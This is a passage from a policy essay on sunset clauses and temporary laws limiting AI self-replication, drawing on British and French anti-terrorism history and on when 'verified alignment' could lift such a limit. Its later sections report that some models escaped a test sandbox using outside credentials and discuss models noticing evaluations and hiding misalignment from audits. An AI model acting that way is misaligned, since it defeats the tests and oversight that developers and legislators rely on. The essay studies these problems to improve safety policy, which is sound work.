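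Expiry dates remain unusual in measures that are not described as emergency measures. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws, proposals and policies on online misinformation from around the world and found that sunset clauses and compulsory reviews were uncommon except in measures adopted for COVID-19. Drafters who presented a limit on AI replication as ordinary technology regulation would probably not think to include an expiry date.

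### Whether an expiry date makes harsh laws easier to pass

Critics of sunset clauses worry that the promise of an end persuades people to accept a law they would otherwise have rejected. Opponents can expect a second chance to defeat the law, with more evidence and with the law due to lapse unless it is renewed. But the expiry date may not last. Prospect cites the first tax cut under President George W. Bush, which passed in 2001 and was due to expire at the end of 2010. Its supporters began trying to remove the date almost immediately.

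Underhill and Ayres report a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Only 5% of permanent bills became law, compared with 13% of bills with a sunset. This gap is weak evidence that sunsets help bills pass, because sponsors may add them to bills that already have a good chance, such as routine funding. Fagan and Bilgel used a statistical model to try to correct for some of this, and estimated that a sunset raises the probability of passage by about 60% on average, for example from 5% to about 8%.

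Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment in 2019 to isolate the effect of the clause. They recruited 1,639 American adults online and gave each a description of one proposed law, either on drug overdoses or on the health of people covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each law came in a liberal, a neutral or a conservative version. For instance, the liberal overdose law allowed supervised injection sites, and the conservative one increased criminal penalties for possessing drugs. The law either had no sunset, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

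Neither kind of sunset changed support overall, but both raised support for the conservative laws. The clearest effect was among liberals, who became more willing to accept laws they would normally oppose. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. Participants also thought Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had a sunset, which the record of renewals suggests was a little optimistic.

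The result is tentative. Underhill and Ayres had expected liberals and conservatives to respond alike, and they came up with explanations for the difference only afterwards. The study had too few participants for reliable subgroup results, they did not correct for running many tests, and the participants were online volunteers, not legislators. Liberals also tended to rate both topics as more important goals. Even so, two of the conservative laws were harsher, because they added criminal penalties and made many people work or volunteer to get health cover. That fits the worry that a sunset clause makes people more willing to accept a severe measure.

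If the finding carried over to AI, adding an expiry date to a bill like Sanders and Casar's would not do much to win over conservatives. Adding one to a conservative government's harsh copying limit might gain some liberal votes. But the political sides on AI are still forming, and an experiment about health policy is weak evidence for how they would respond.

Whether easier passage is a drawback depends on the law. If self-replicating models were months away and Congress would pass only a temporary limit, the expiry date would make protection possible. The objection is stronger where the expiry date wins support for powers that the danger doesn't call for, such as a register of every household device that can run a model. A sponsor might then accept a sunset expecting to remove it later, as the supporters of the tax cut did. Opponents can protect themselves by asking who will decide on renewal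 and what that person would have to show, since an expiry date is a very weak limit if a president can renew the law with a signature.

### How long the term should be

A term that suits a detention power may be much too long for a limit on AI. One common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If task horizons double every four months, they double six times in a two-year term, a 64-fold increase. A legislature that set a limit when models could manage one-hour tasks would next vote on it when they could manage 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work. If doubling took seven months, the increase would still be about elevenfold. By then the limit might be far too weak, or the reason for it might have changed.

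Shorter terms keep the law more up to date, but they require more renewal votes, any of which could fail. The table assumes four-month doublings and a 0.95 chance that each renewal passes.

| Term | Doublings in one term | A one-hour horizon becomes | Renewals over ten years | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.5 | 2.8 hours | 20 | 36% |
| One year | 3 | 8 hours | 10 | 60% |
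| Two years | 6 | 64 hours | 5 | 77% |
| Five years | 15 | 32,768 hours | 2 | 90% |

The five-year row implies tasks that would take one person about 16 years, which is further than the trend can be trusted. Still, it suggests that a legislature choosing a five-year term would have almost no idea what kind of system its limit would apply to at the end. Assuming equal chances of renewal for every term length is also a simplification. A doubtful legislator may accept a six-month extension more readily than a five-year one, although Congress's run of short extensions for Section 702 ended in a lapse.

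A copying limit could expire every two years while the regulator publishes test results every six months, so that legislators would never vote on figures more than one and a half doublings old. Britain's Coronavirus Act attached a vote to each six-monthly review, which gave MPs more chances to end it. The same rule for a copying limit would add three votes to every two-year term, and an unrelated dispute could end the limit at any of them. Publishing the results without a vote would avoid that risk, but it would also let a legislature ignore them until the next expiry date.

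## How a temporary limit becomes ordinary law

A legislature can let a temporary law end but keep most of its powers by putting them in a permanent law, a process called normalisation. Britain took nearly 26 years to do this with its anti-terrorism powers, and France took a little under six. Both governments gave up some powers, softened others, and gave a different reason for keeping the rest than they had given for taking them.

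### Britain, 1974 to 2000

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Four days later the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, asked the House of Commons for powers he called "Draconian" and "unprecedented in peace time", according to Hansard (1974), the official record of parliamentary debates. Parliament approved them by the end of the week.

The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and let the Home Secretary ban similar groups. He could also issue exclusion orders, which allowed suspects to be expelled from Great Britain or kept out, in either case without trial. Police could arrest someone they suspected of involvement in terrorism without suspecting a particular offence, and hold that person for 48 hours, or for seven days if the Home Secretary agreed. They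 could also check travellers to and from Ireland. In the main debate on the bill, Jenkins said he had limited the power to ban groups to Northern Irish affairs because only a wholly exceptional situation could justify such a power (Hansard, 1974). All the powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

Jenkins took the idea of exclusion orders from a 1939 law whose title also called it temporary, much as Roosevelt's government had reused Wilson's labour rules. By April 1975 the IRA had called a ceasefire, but Jenkins told MPs that he still regarded the Act as "essentially temporary legislation" and that it would be very rash to let it lapse during a fragile ceasefire and then find the danger had returned (Hansard, 1975). This kind of argument supports renewal both during a bombing campaign and after it stops. Parliament renewed the Act in May and replaced it in 1976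 with a similar one that needed renewal only once a year.

A 1984 newsletter quoted in Irish Left Archive's *Prevention of Terrorism Act* describes years of "almost routine renewal", until the Labour opposition abstained in 1982. The Conservative government then asked Lord Jellicoe to review the Act, and Parliament passed a new version in 1984. The original Act was a response to the IRA, but the new version also let police use the arrest power against people they suspected of international terrorism.

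The second reason became the main one as the conflict in Northern Ireland wound down. In 1996 Lord Lloyd, a senior judge, reported after an official inquiry that Britain would need permanent anti-terrorism laws even if Northern Ireland had a lasting peace. The Good Friday Agreement followed in 1998. That year police detained 20 people under the temporary Act in connection with Northern Irish terrorism and 25 in connection with international terrorism. In 1999 the figures were 12 and 87, according to Hansard (2000).

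Jack Straw, by then the Labour Home Secretary, introduced the bill for a permanent law in December 1999. He told MPs that some groups had not accepted the peace, and pointed to the bombs that had killed 257 people at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam the year before (Hansard, 1999). The resulting Terrorism Act 2000 dropped exclusion orders and an offence that could catch people who failed to report suspicions arising in home life. Judges, rather than ministers, would now decide whether police could hold a suspect beyond 48 hours. Banned groups could appeal to a new commission.

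The Act was also broader than the law it replaced. The Home Office's official notes, *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000), explain that the earlier law had never applied to domestic terrorism unconnected with Northern Ireland, while the new one covered terrorism of every kind, including the disruption of key computer systems. Straw answered that he had raised the threshold in another respect, from "violence" to "serious violence". A review clause also replaced the sunset clause, so the main provisions no longer needed an annual vote, and ministers would instead send Parliament an annual report.

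The softening probably made the permanent law easier to pass. Straw reminded MPs that Labour in opposition had objected to exclusion orders, ministers extending detention and the reporting offence, and he had now dealt with all three. Statewatch's *UK* (2000), a critical account from a civil liberties group, pointed out that a party which had spent years opposing renewal had produced a permanent law wider than the temporary ones. Kevin McNamara, a Labour MP who had supported the 1974 Act, spoke in the 1999 debate of his "stupidity" in believing it would last only six months.

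Straw also assured MPs that the police wouldn't use the Act against demonstrations. In 2003 police used its stop-and-search power, which required no suspicion, on a student on his way to protest at a London arms fair. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the power was too broad. The government replaced it in 2011 with an order that the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Terrorism Act 2000 (Remedial) Order 2011* (2011) describes as temporary, pending a similar permanent provision. In 2025 the government used the Act to ban Palestine Action, whose activists had damaged two military aircraft, and the group's co-founder challenged the ban in court. That use was at least foreseeable, since Douglas Hogg, a Conservative, had asked in the 1999 debate why people who broke into a mink farm should count as terrorists.

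### France, 2015 to 2021

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law from the Algerian war. Prefects, who represent the state in each region, could order searches of homes by day or night without a judge's approval. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day. Officials could also close bars and theatres, forbid gatherings and keep named people out of an area.

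Officials soon used the emergency powers against people who had nothing to do with the attacks. Before the Paris climate summit that December, the minister put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the house arrests. It reasoned that the 1955 law did not require a house arrest to be related to the danger that had led to the emergency, and that the police were already stretched.

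President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency by six months. It voted for six extensions in all, the last of them until 1 November 2017.

Two days before that date, President Macron signed a law on internal security and terrorism, known as SILT. It dropped the general powers to close venues and to ban people from an area. Searches now needed a judge's approval. The law replaced house arrest with an order not to leave one's town, which could require reporting to the police at most once a day and could last no more than 12 months in total. Prefects could still close places of worship for up to six months if the preaching there encouraged terrorism, and could set up security zones around events.

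The 1955 law requires an imminent danger, but Macron's government argued that the terrorist threat had become lasting and that France needed ordinary tools for it so that it could leave the emergency safely. Parliament was not entirely persuaded and gave the four main measures an expiry date at the end of 2020. It later postponed the date to July 2021, and made the measures permanent on 30 July. The government also wanted to apply the movement restrictions for up to two years to some people who had served sentences for terrorism, but the Constitutional Council struck this down.

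An individual suspect is clearly better off under SILT than under the emergency, since a judge has to approve the search and officials may use the measures only to prevent terrorism. Officials could not have used it to confine the activists of 2015. But a future suspect can no longer expect the powers to lapse. The 1955 law also remains available, and the government used it in New Caledonia in 2024, so France can still declare an emergency to get the harsher powers even though it now has the milder ones permanently.

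### When a new reason is a good one

Keeping a power for a new and sound reason is not an abuse. Lloyd wrote before the attacks of 2001 and 2005, and the House of Commons Library's *Key Issues for the New Parliament 2010* (2010) puts terrorism-related deaths in Great Britain since 2001 at 59. Parliament wrote the 1974 Act in days, but the 2000 Act followed a long inquiry and a public consultation. If the old powers had lapsed in 1998, MPs might have rushed to replace them after the next bomb, probably with less care.

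It is easier to justify a power for a new reason when the power already exists. In 1999 nobody had to show that a country without seven-day detention would need to introduce it for international suspects. Straw could say that the death toll since 1974, more than 2,000, would unquestionably have been higher without the powers, and no MP could check, because Britain had not gone without them. The police were used to the powers and would have noticed losing them. Parliament might well have rejected some of the powers if it had considered them from scratch, but nobody can say which.

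### Reasons that alignment would not remove

A temporary limit on AI copying could also become ordinary law. Suppose a government bans self-replication because misaligned models might spread, and developers then learn to verify alignment. Bostrom and Shulman's safety argument applies only during their critical period, but their three general reasons for regulating AI reproduction have no time limit.

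Mass-produced minds could outvote everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can make minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. In a constituency where the winner leads by 2,000 votes, 2,001 copies loyal to the runner-up would change the result. Verified alignment could make this worse, because a party that ran a million aligned copies could count on their votes.

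This reason matters only where AIs can vote, and no country lets them. If one did, a rule about voting would address the problem more directly than a rule about copying. For example, an original and all its copies might share one vote. One argument for a cap on copying instead is that, if the copies have the moral status of persons, a millionth of a vote is close to none, and it may be less wrong to prevent the millionth copy than to create it without political rights. But the cap would have to cover copies that humans order, not just self-replication, since a political party could have copies made to vote for it.

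Cheap reproduction could also exhaust a social safety net. Suppose a country of a million people pays each of them $10,000 a year, and an AI and its copies also qualify. If the number of AIs doubles every month, one AI becomes more than a million in 20 months, and the bill more than doubles. A human population growing at 1% a year would take about 70 years to double the bill. This is why Bostrom and Shulman think a universal basic income would require limits on reproduction in the short run, not just the very long run.

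Concern for the safety net supports a limit on claimants. The state could refuse payments to new copies for some years, or require whoever makes a copy to set aside money for its upkeep. Copies that earn more than they cost might add to the fund, though if enough of them compete for the same work, their wages will fall towards the price of the computing they run on. An AI that started one extra instance for an hour to handle heavy traffic would cost the safety net nothing, yet a ban on self-replication would forbid that instance along with the copies that claim payments.

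The third reason is the welfare of the copies themselves. Firms and states may lack the sympathy that parents usually feel, so they might make minds that live badly because of how they are built or treated. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that regulation must prevent this. The concern would justify something like a licence, under which a company could make as many copies as it liked if it met a standard for how they live. Alignment would not supply that standard, and it might even hide the problem, because an AI trained to want what its overseers want may not complain.

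A licence of this kind would mainly affect human-ordered copying, which a ban on self-replication allows. One could argue that an AI is a better judge of its copy's prospects than a company is, but this argument is weakened by Bostrom and Shulman's warning that makers can engineer a mind to consent to its own misery. Still, the welfare reason supports checking both kinds of copying, and gives no special support to the safety law's ban on self-replication.

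These limits most resemble the safety limit in how they would be enforced. Any of them would need a record of who runs which copies, and Bostrom and Shulman think that protecting digital minds may require monitoring privately owned computers. A government that had built a register and an inspectorate for safety would therefore have a sound reason to keep both, and could easily keep the ban as well.

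### One reason for each restriction

A legislature could guard against temporary limits becoming ordinary law by stating a single reason for each limit and ending the limit when that reason no longer holds. A government that wanted to keep it for another reason would have to pass a new law. Data protection law has a somewhat similar rule. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally cannot reuse it for an incompatible one.

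Whether the rule has any effect depends on three details. First, the reason has to bind officials each time they use the power. Otherwise they can do what the French minister did to the climate activists. Second, the reason has to be capable of ending. SILT's stated purpose is to prevent terrorism, but no one will ever be able to announce that terrorism is over. "Preventing harm from AI" would be as useless, whereas "preventing models from starting copies that their overseers do not intend" at least describes something a tester can look for. Third, the new law has to justify each restriction separately. Parliament passed new Acts in 1984 and 2000, but each put the old powers and the new reason into one bill, so an MP who wanted seven-day detention only for IRA suspects had to accept or reject the whole bill at the final vote.

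Suppose a country bans AI self-replication in 2028, and the law's only stated reason is the danger from misaligned models. In 2031 testers verify that one model is aligned. By then the country is seriously considering votes for some AIs but has not decided how to count copies.

If the law had instead stated its purpose as "public safety and democratic order", the minister could keep the ban on the verified model by citing the unsettled voting rules. A hospital's model then could not start a second instance on a busy night, even though nobody has proposed letting it vote. A political party could still order thousands of copies, because the ban covers only self-replication. Nobody would have checked whether the ban helps protect elections, because the law would not have required it.

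If the ban rests on a single reason, it ends for a model once that reason no longer applies, and a minister who worries about elections has to introduce a bill about elections. That bill may fail, or a budget may delay it for two years. The gap is harmless as long as no AI can vote, because the copies gain no political power from existing. Parliament could write the rule for copies into the same law that gives AIs the vote. Granting the vote first would be unwise, since there might then be enough copies to defeat the rule.

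The remedy works less well for copies that might have bad lives. Suppose the 2028 law had also capped copies ordered by humans, for the same safety reason. On the day the cap ended, a company could start ten million instances of a mind that might be suffering, and a welfare law passed a year later would come too late for them. A six-month extension, available only if the government had already published a welfare bill, would cover part of the gap. Ministers would probably use it every time, so the law should allow only one extension per restriction.

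Giving each limit its own reason also makes limits harder to pass. In a parliament of 100, 35 members might want a ban on self-replication for safety, and another 20 might want it because they fear mass-produced voters. Together they have a majority, but if the bill gives safety as its only reason and ends when alignment is verified, the 20 may drop out and the ban may fail while models are still dangerous. The sponsors will be tempted to write in both reasons, and someone who expects self-replicating models within months might reasonably accept that. A better bargain would offer the 20 a separate clause on voting that lasts as long as their worry does.

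The rule also cannot stop an official from giving the permitted reason while acting on another. A minister worried about the next election could say that the hospital's model had not been tested thoroughly enough, and a court would find it hard to disagree unless the law had already defined a thorough test.

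## Whether verified alignment can serve as the condition for lifting

A law that ends a copying limit once testers verify a model's alignment has to define verification, or a minister can always call the testing incomplete. A bad definition can be too strict for any model to meet, or so loose that a dangerous model meets it easily.

### Finke's four tests

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and asks what condition should lead them to raise the cap. He judges each candidate by four tests. An accurate condition holds only when the dangers have fallen, even though companies will try hard to satisfy it on paper and other groups may try to block it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it holds. A condition preserves sovereignty if each state keeps a plausible way out in case its view of AI changes.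 A condition has precedent if earlier treaties successfully used something similar.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from it. The fear makes them willing to accept intrusive terms, and the expected gains make it expensive to keep a limit that is no longer needed. A government that feared AI less would probably care more about the other tests. Sovereignty would matter less for a national copying limit, since a parliament can repeal its own law.

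His grades for each type of condition are as follows.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
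| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Verified alignment belongs under preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. Preparedness is the only type of condition graded high for accuracy, but the grade seems to describe an ideal version. Finke sketches several ways to measure preparedness, recommends none of them, and says how best to do it is an open problem. The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks generous, since he doubts that a lack of incidents under a limit shows what would happen without the limit. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

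He also surveyed eight arms-control and environmental treaties (counting the two ozone agreements as one) and found that none specifies when its goal has been met. They mostly set out how a state may leave with the goal unmet. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal. This precedent is discouraging, but some of these treaties did not need an end condition. The states that signed the ban on biological weapons did not intend to bring those weapons back, whereas most people who want a temporary limit on AI copying want to allow it eventually. The moratoria on whaling and on some laboratory research are closer comparisons, because their sponsors tied the end to scientific findings.

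Finke's recommendation postpones the question. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, perhaps because research had not produced a usable definition of alignment, they would have to either extend the agreement by two years or let it end, which would leave no limit at all.

### Exit conditions for digital minds

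*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* sorts exit conditions into four classes. The essay is about when to stop preventing the creation of digital minds and does not discuss copying them, but the classes apply fairly well to limits on replication. Risk-reduction conditions require a danger, such as mass digital suffering or interference with AI safety, to fall to a suitably low level. Technological conditions require an invention, such as an aligned AI with general abilities or a reliable way to monitor a system's welfare. Epistemic conditions require knowledge, such as which systems are digital minds and what is good for them. Societal conditions include democratic support, international agreements and institutions able to protect these minds.

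"Verified alignment" combines the technological and epistemic classes of condition. A company could meet the technological condition but not the epistemic one if it built an aligned model that nobody could show to be aligned. If the law required only alignment, the company would have a good claim to release but could not prove it.

The essay also suggests stricter exit conditions where a transition would be hard to reverse. An operator can shut down surplus instances in its own data centre in an afternoon, but nobody can recall copies that have spread to strangers' televisions. A parliament could therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for raising a cap on human-ordered copies than for letting a model replicate itself on outside machines.

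### What "verified" could mean

The most demanding meaning of "verified" is mathematical proof. Finke describes a research agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who propose extracting algorithms from a neural network, writing the safety requirements as code, and attaching a proof that the algorithms satisfy them. He notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. Even a successful proof would show only that the algorithms meet the written requirements, and nobody knows how to write "does what its overseers intend" as code. A narrower property should be easier to prove, such as that no second instance can start without a human's cryptographic key. But that is a property of the software around the model, and it would hold whether or not the model was aligned.

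An expert finding is the loosest meaning. A panel looks at whatever evidence exists and declares itself satisfied.

Test results depend heavily on who does the testing, though they seem more objective. Finke recounts an exercise in which a developer rewarded testers for getting harmful content past its safeguards. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A law that had required 3,000 hours of testing would have certified the system before the public found these failures.

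A safety case combines all of these kinds of evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

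Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

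The claim about pervasive misalignment rests on four sub-claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training of the current models, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Each sub-claim is meant to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to make it very unlikely. That works if the four could be wrong independently of one another. But if models can hide misalignment from an assessment, earlier models may have hidden it too, and the experience with them would be less reassuring than it looks.

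A safety case also covers only the context it describes. Anthropic's argument relies partly on monitoring, sandboxes (sealed test environments) and the security of the weights, all of which depend on Anthropic controlling the machines. A copy that started itself on somebody else's server would run without these protections, so even a perfect case for running a model at Anthropic would not justify letting it replicate.

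### Where the evidence stands

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 recorded that the company had assessed another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", a slightly worse rating. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The rating can worsen while the scores improve because a more capable model can do more harm if the audit has missed something, so a legislature could not use the audit score as a substitute for the rating.

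The ratings come from the developer, and outside evaluators do not always test alignment. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and studied how much it might speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment in its summary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November and also rated "low". According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

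The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is well within chance, since with 1,800 trials the margin of error on each figure is nearly a percentage point. The fall from 39% is large, but it coincided with a rise in suspicion. The two versions of the new model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

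cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures behind that statement. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the behaviour, in size or even in direction. A model that suspects a test might be on its best behaviour. It might also do something reckless because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

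Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much reasoning about being tested affects a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

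Both findings could be right, because mentioning a test is different from acting on it, and researchers can cause a change in a model that rarely happens by itself. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations were unreliable. If a law had required this evaluator's certificate, the model's status would have depended on what the law did by default.

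### How many trials a million copies would need

Verifying even a perfectly candid model would take an enormous number of trials. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of consequential actions. The chance that testers see no failures in n independent actions is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which is about 0.05 when pn = 3, so testers can rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

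Suppose a million copies each take 1,000 consequential actions a day, for a total of a billion. The failure rate per action must then be at most one in a billion to keep expected failures to one a day or fewer, and testers need about 3 billion trials without a failure to verify that rate. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion trials. The number of trials required grows in proportion to the number of copies.

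| Running copies | Consequential actions a day | Clean trials needed to bound expected failures at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |

If a model had passed all 1,800 of Anthropic's scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in 600 actions, which allows about 1.7 million failures a day across the million copies. The actual result, 3.1%, is weak evidence about ordinary use because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model. But the comparison gives an idea of how far current testing is from a statistical guarantee.

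One failure a day may also be the wrong target, because the acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure does. A million copies could send thousands of rude emails a day without justifying a law, but one attack on a power grid a day would be far too many. Verifying that the expected rate is no more than one such attack in ten years would take about 11 trillion trials without a failure.

A growing fleet could supply its own trials. After 3,000 clean trials, a regulator could allow one copy, whose 1,000 actions a day would add a third to the evidence on its first day. The cap could then rise by a third each day, going from one copy to a million in about 48 days if nothing went wrong. But somebody would have to check whether each action was a failure. At a minute per action, checking the 3 billion actions needed to reach a million copies would take about 25,000 years of full-time work.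 In practice other AI models would do the checking, and they might miss the same failures as the models they check.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule of 3/n assumes that trials are independent, but copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose testers reach 3 billion trials by running 3,000 scenarios a million times each, and that whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the scenario. They then have about 3,000 independent trials, which raises the bound from one in a billion to one in 1,000. That bound allows a million failures a day.

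When copies share a flaw, the same average failure rate can also describe very different risks. An average of one failure a day could mean that one copy makes one mistake every day, which an operator can deal with. It could also mean that 1,000 copies fail together about once every three years, perhaps because a date, a phrase in a widely read web page or a software update triggers the same fault in all of them. Failures on that scale could overwhelm whoever had to respond. A human workforce has some protection against this because people have different faults.

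Trials bound a model's failure rate under test, but the legal condition concerns its failure rate in use, and the two can differ if the model recognises tests. If a model recognised 43% of tests at random and behaved well whenever it did, only the other 57% would be informative, and testers would need about 5.3 billion trials to get 3 billion useful ones. More money would solve that problem. But recognition is probably not random, because a scenario in which a model could steal its own weights is much more suspicious than one about formatting a spreadsheet. If the model recognises every dangerous scenario as a test and behaves well in it, no number of trials will show how it would behave in such a scenario in real use.

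*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) offers a partial solution. Some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested comes from the task itself, because developers do not yet give models many high-stakes tasks. But if the same tasks occur in deployment, the model will be equally suspicious there, and the test remains a fair sample. This may be true of a hospital's model that starts extra instances on a busy night, a situation testers could imitate closely. It seems less likely to be true of a model on an unguarded network with a real chance to spread.

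Testers could also look inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test and then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. An outside laboratory could use this technique only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals. The researchers also knew about the difference in behaviour because they had trained it into the model, and an unknown difference would be much harder to target.

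### What a finding would cover

Verification applies to one set of weights under stated safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and the difference is that Fable has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A certificate that named only the weights would cover both, even though a self-replicating agent that can carry out a cyberattack is more worrying than one whose safeguards block it.

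Altered copies are harder to verify. The 39%, 21% and 3.1% sandbox results come from successive models in one product line, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The difference was probably harmless in that case, but under a copying limit it would matter whether a company could have one version certified and copy another. A regulator could use a fingerprint of the weight file to detect any change, but not to tell whether the change mattered. Requiring a full set of trials after every small correction would give companies a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

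Certifying a training method instead, so that any model trained that way counts as aligned, would spare each new release its own 3 billion trials. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September and again in November. But a method that worked on old models could fail on new ones. One limitation Anthropic lists in its *Risk Report* is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A method that worked on models below a certain size might be certified for models up to that size, with new trials above it.

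Companies already base their argument for a new model on the argument for the previous one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that Anthropic presented the alignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as a set of changes from its previous argument. The new model's stronger covert capabilities and other advances weakened some of the supporting claims, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still had more support than they needed. The commentary tentatively agrees with the "low" risk rating but raises the concern that a company can dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. A lifting condition would need to state which result makes the certificate lapse and requires a new argument from the beginning. Finke similarly encourages companies to turn the conditions they consider necessary for a release into sufficient ones.

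### Lifting too early and never lifting

Adding more tests can increase both the share of misaligned models that pass and the share of aligned models that fail. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and a test catches 80% of misaligned models but wrongly fails 5% of aligned ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 2.3%. If 80% of misaligned models pass because they recognize the test, a pass lowers that chance only to 8.6%.

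A cautious legislature might respond by requiring ten tests. If an aligned model's wrong failures are independent across tests, it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. A misaligned model that recognises tests will recognise the ninth as easily as the first, so its chance of passing stays at about 80%. Of the models that pass all ten, 13% are misaligned, a higher share than before testing. The numbers are invented and the example is extreme, but it shows why adding similar tests is a poor remedy. Different kinds of evidence would help more, such as internal readings, monitored use and attempts to train a model to deceive the same tests.

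Redwood Research, an AI safety group, similarly concludes that if models often notice audits and can hide misalignment when they do, we should not expect audits to catch a misaligned model. The group suggests measuring how well models can notice audits and hide misalignment, and trusting clean audits only to the extent that those abilities are weak. A drafter could require these measurements. But these abilities tend to grow with general capability, so audits would provide weaker evidence as models improved.

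The error of never lifting the limit is easier to overlook. If the law demanded 3 billion clean trials, each checked by a human, no model would qualify, and parliament would have passed a permanent ban and called it temporary. That ban could deprive patients and students of the copies' help, and it could harm the AIs themselves if they have interests. Someone who thinks misaligned copies could end civilisation may accept those losses, but they should then argue openly for a permanent ban, because people who voted for a temporary one expected a condition that a safe model could meet.

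### Expert consensus as the trigger

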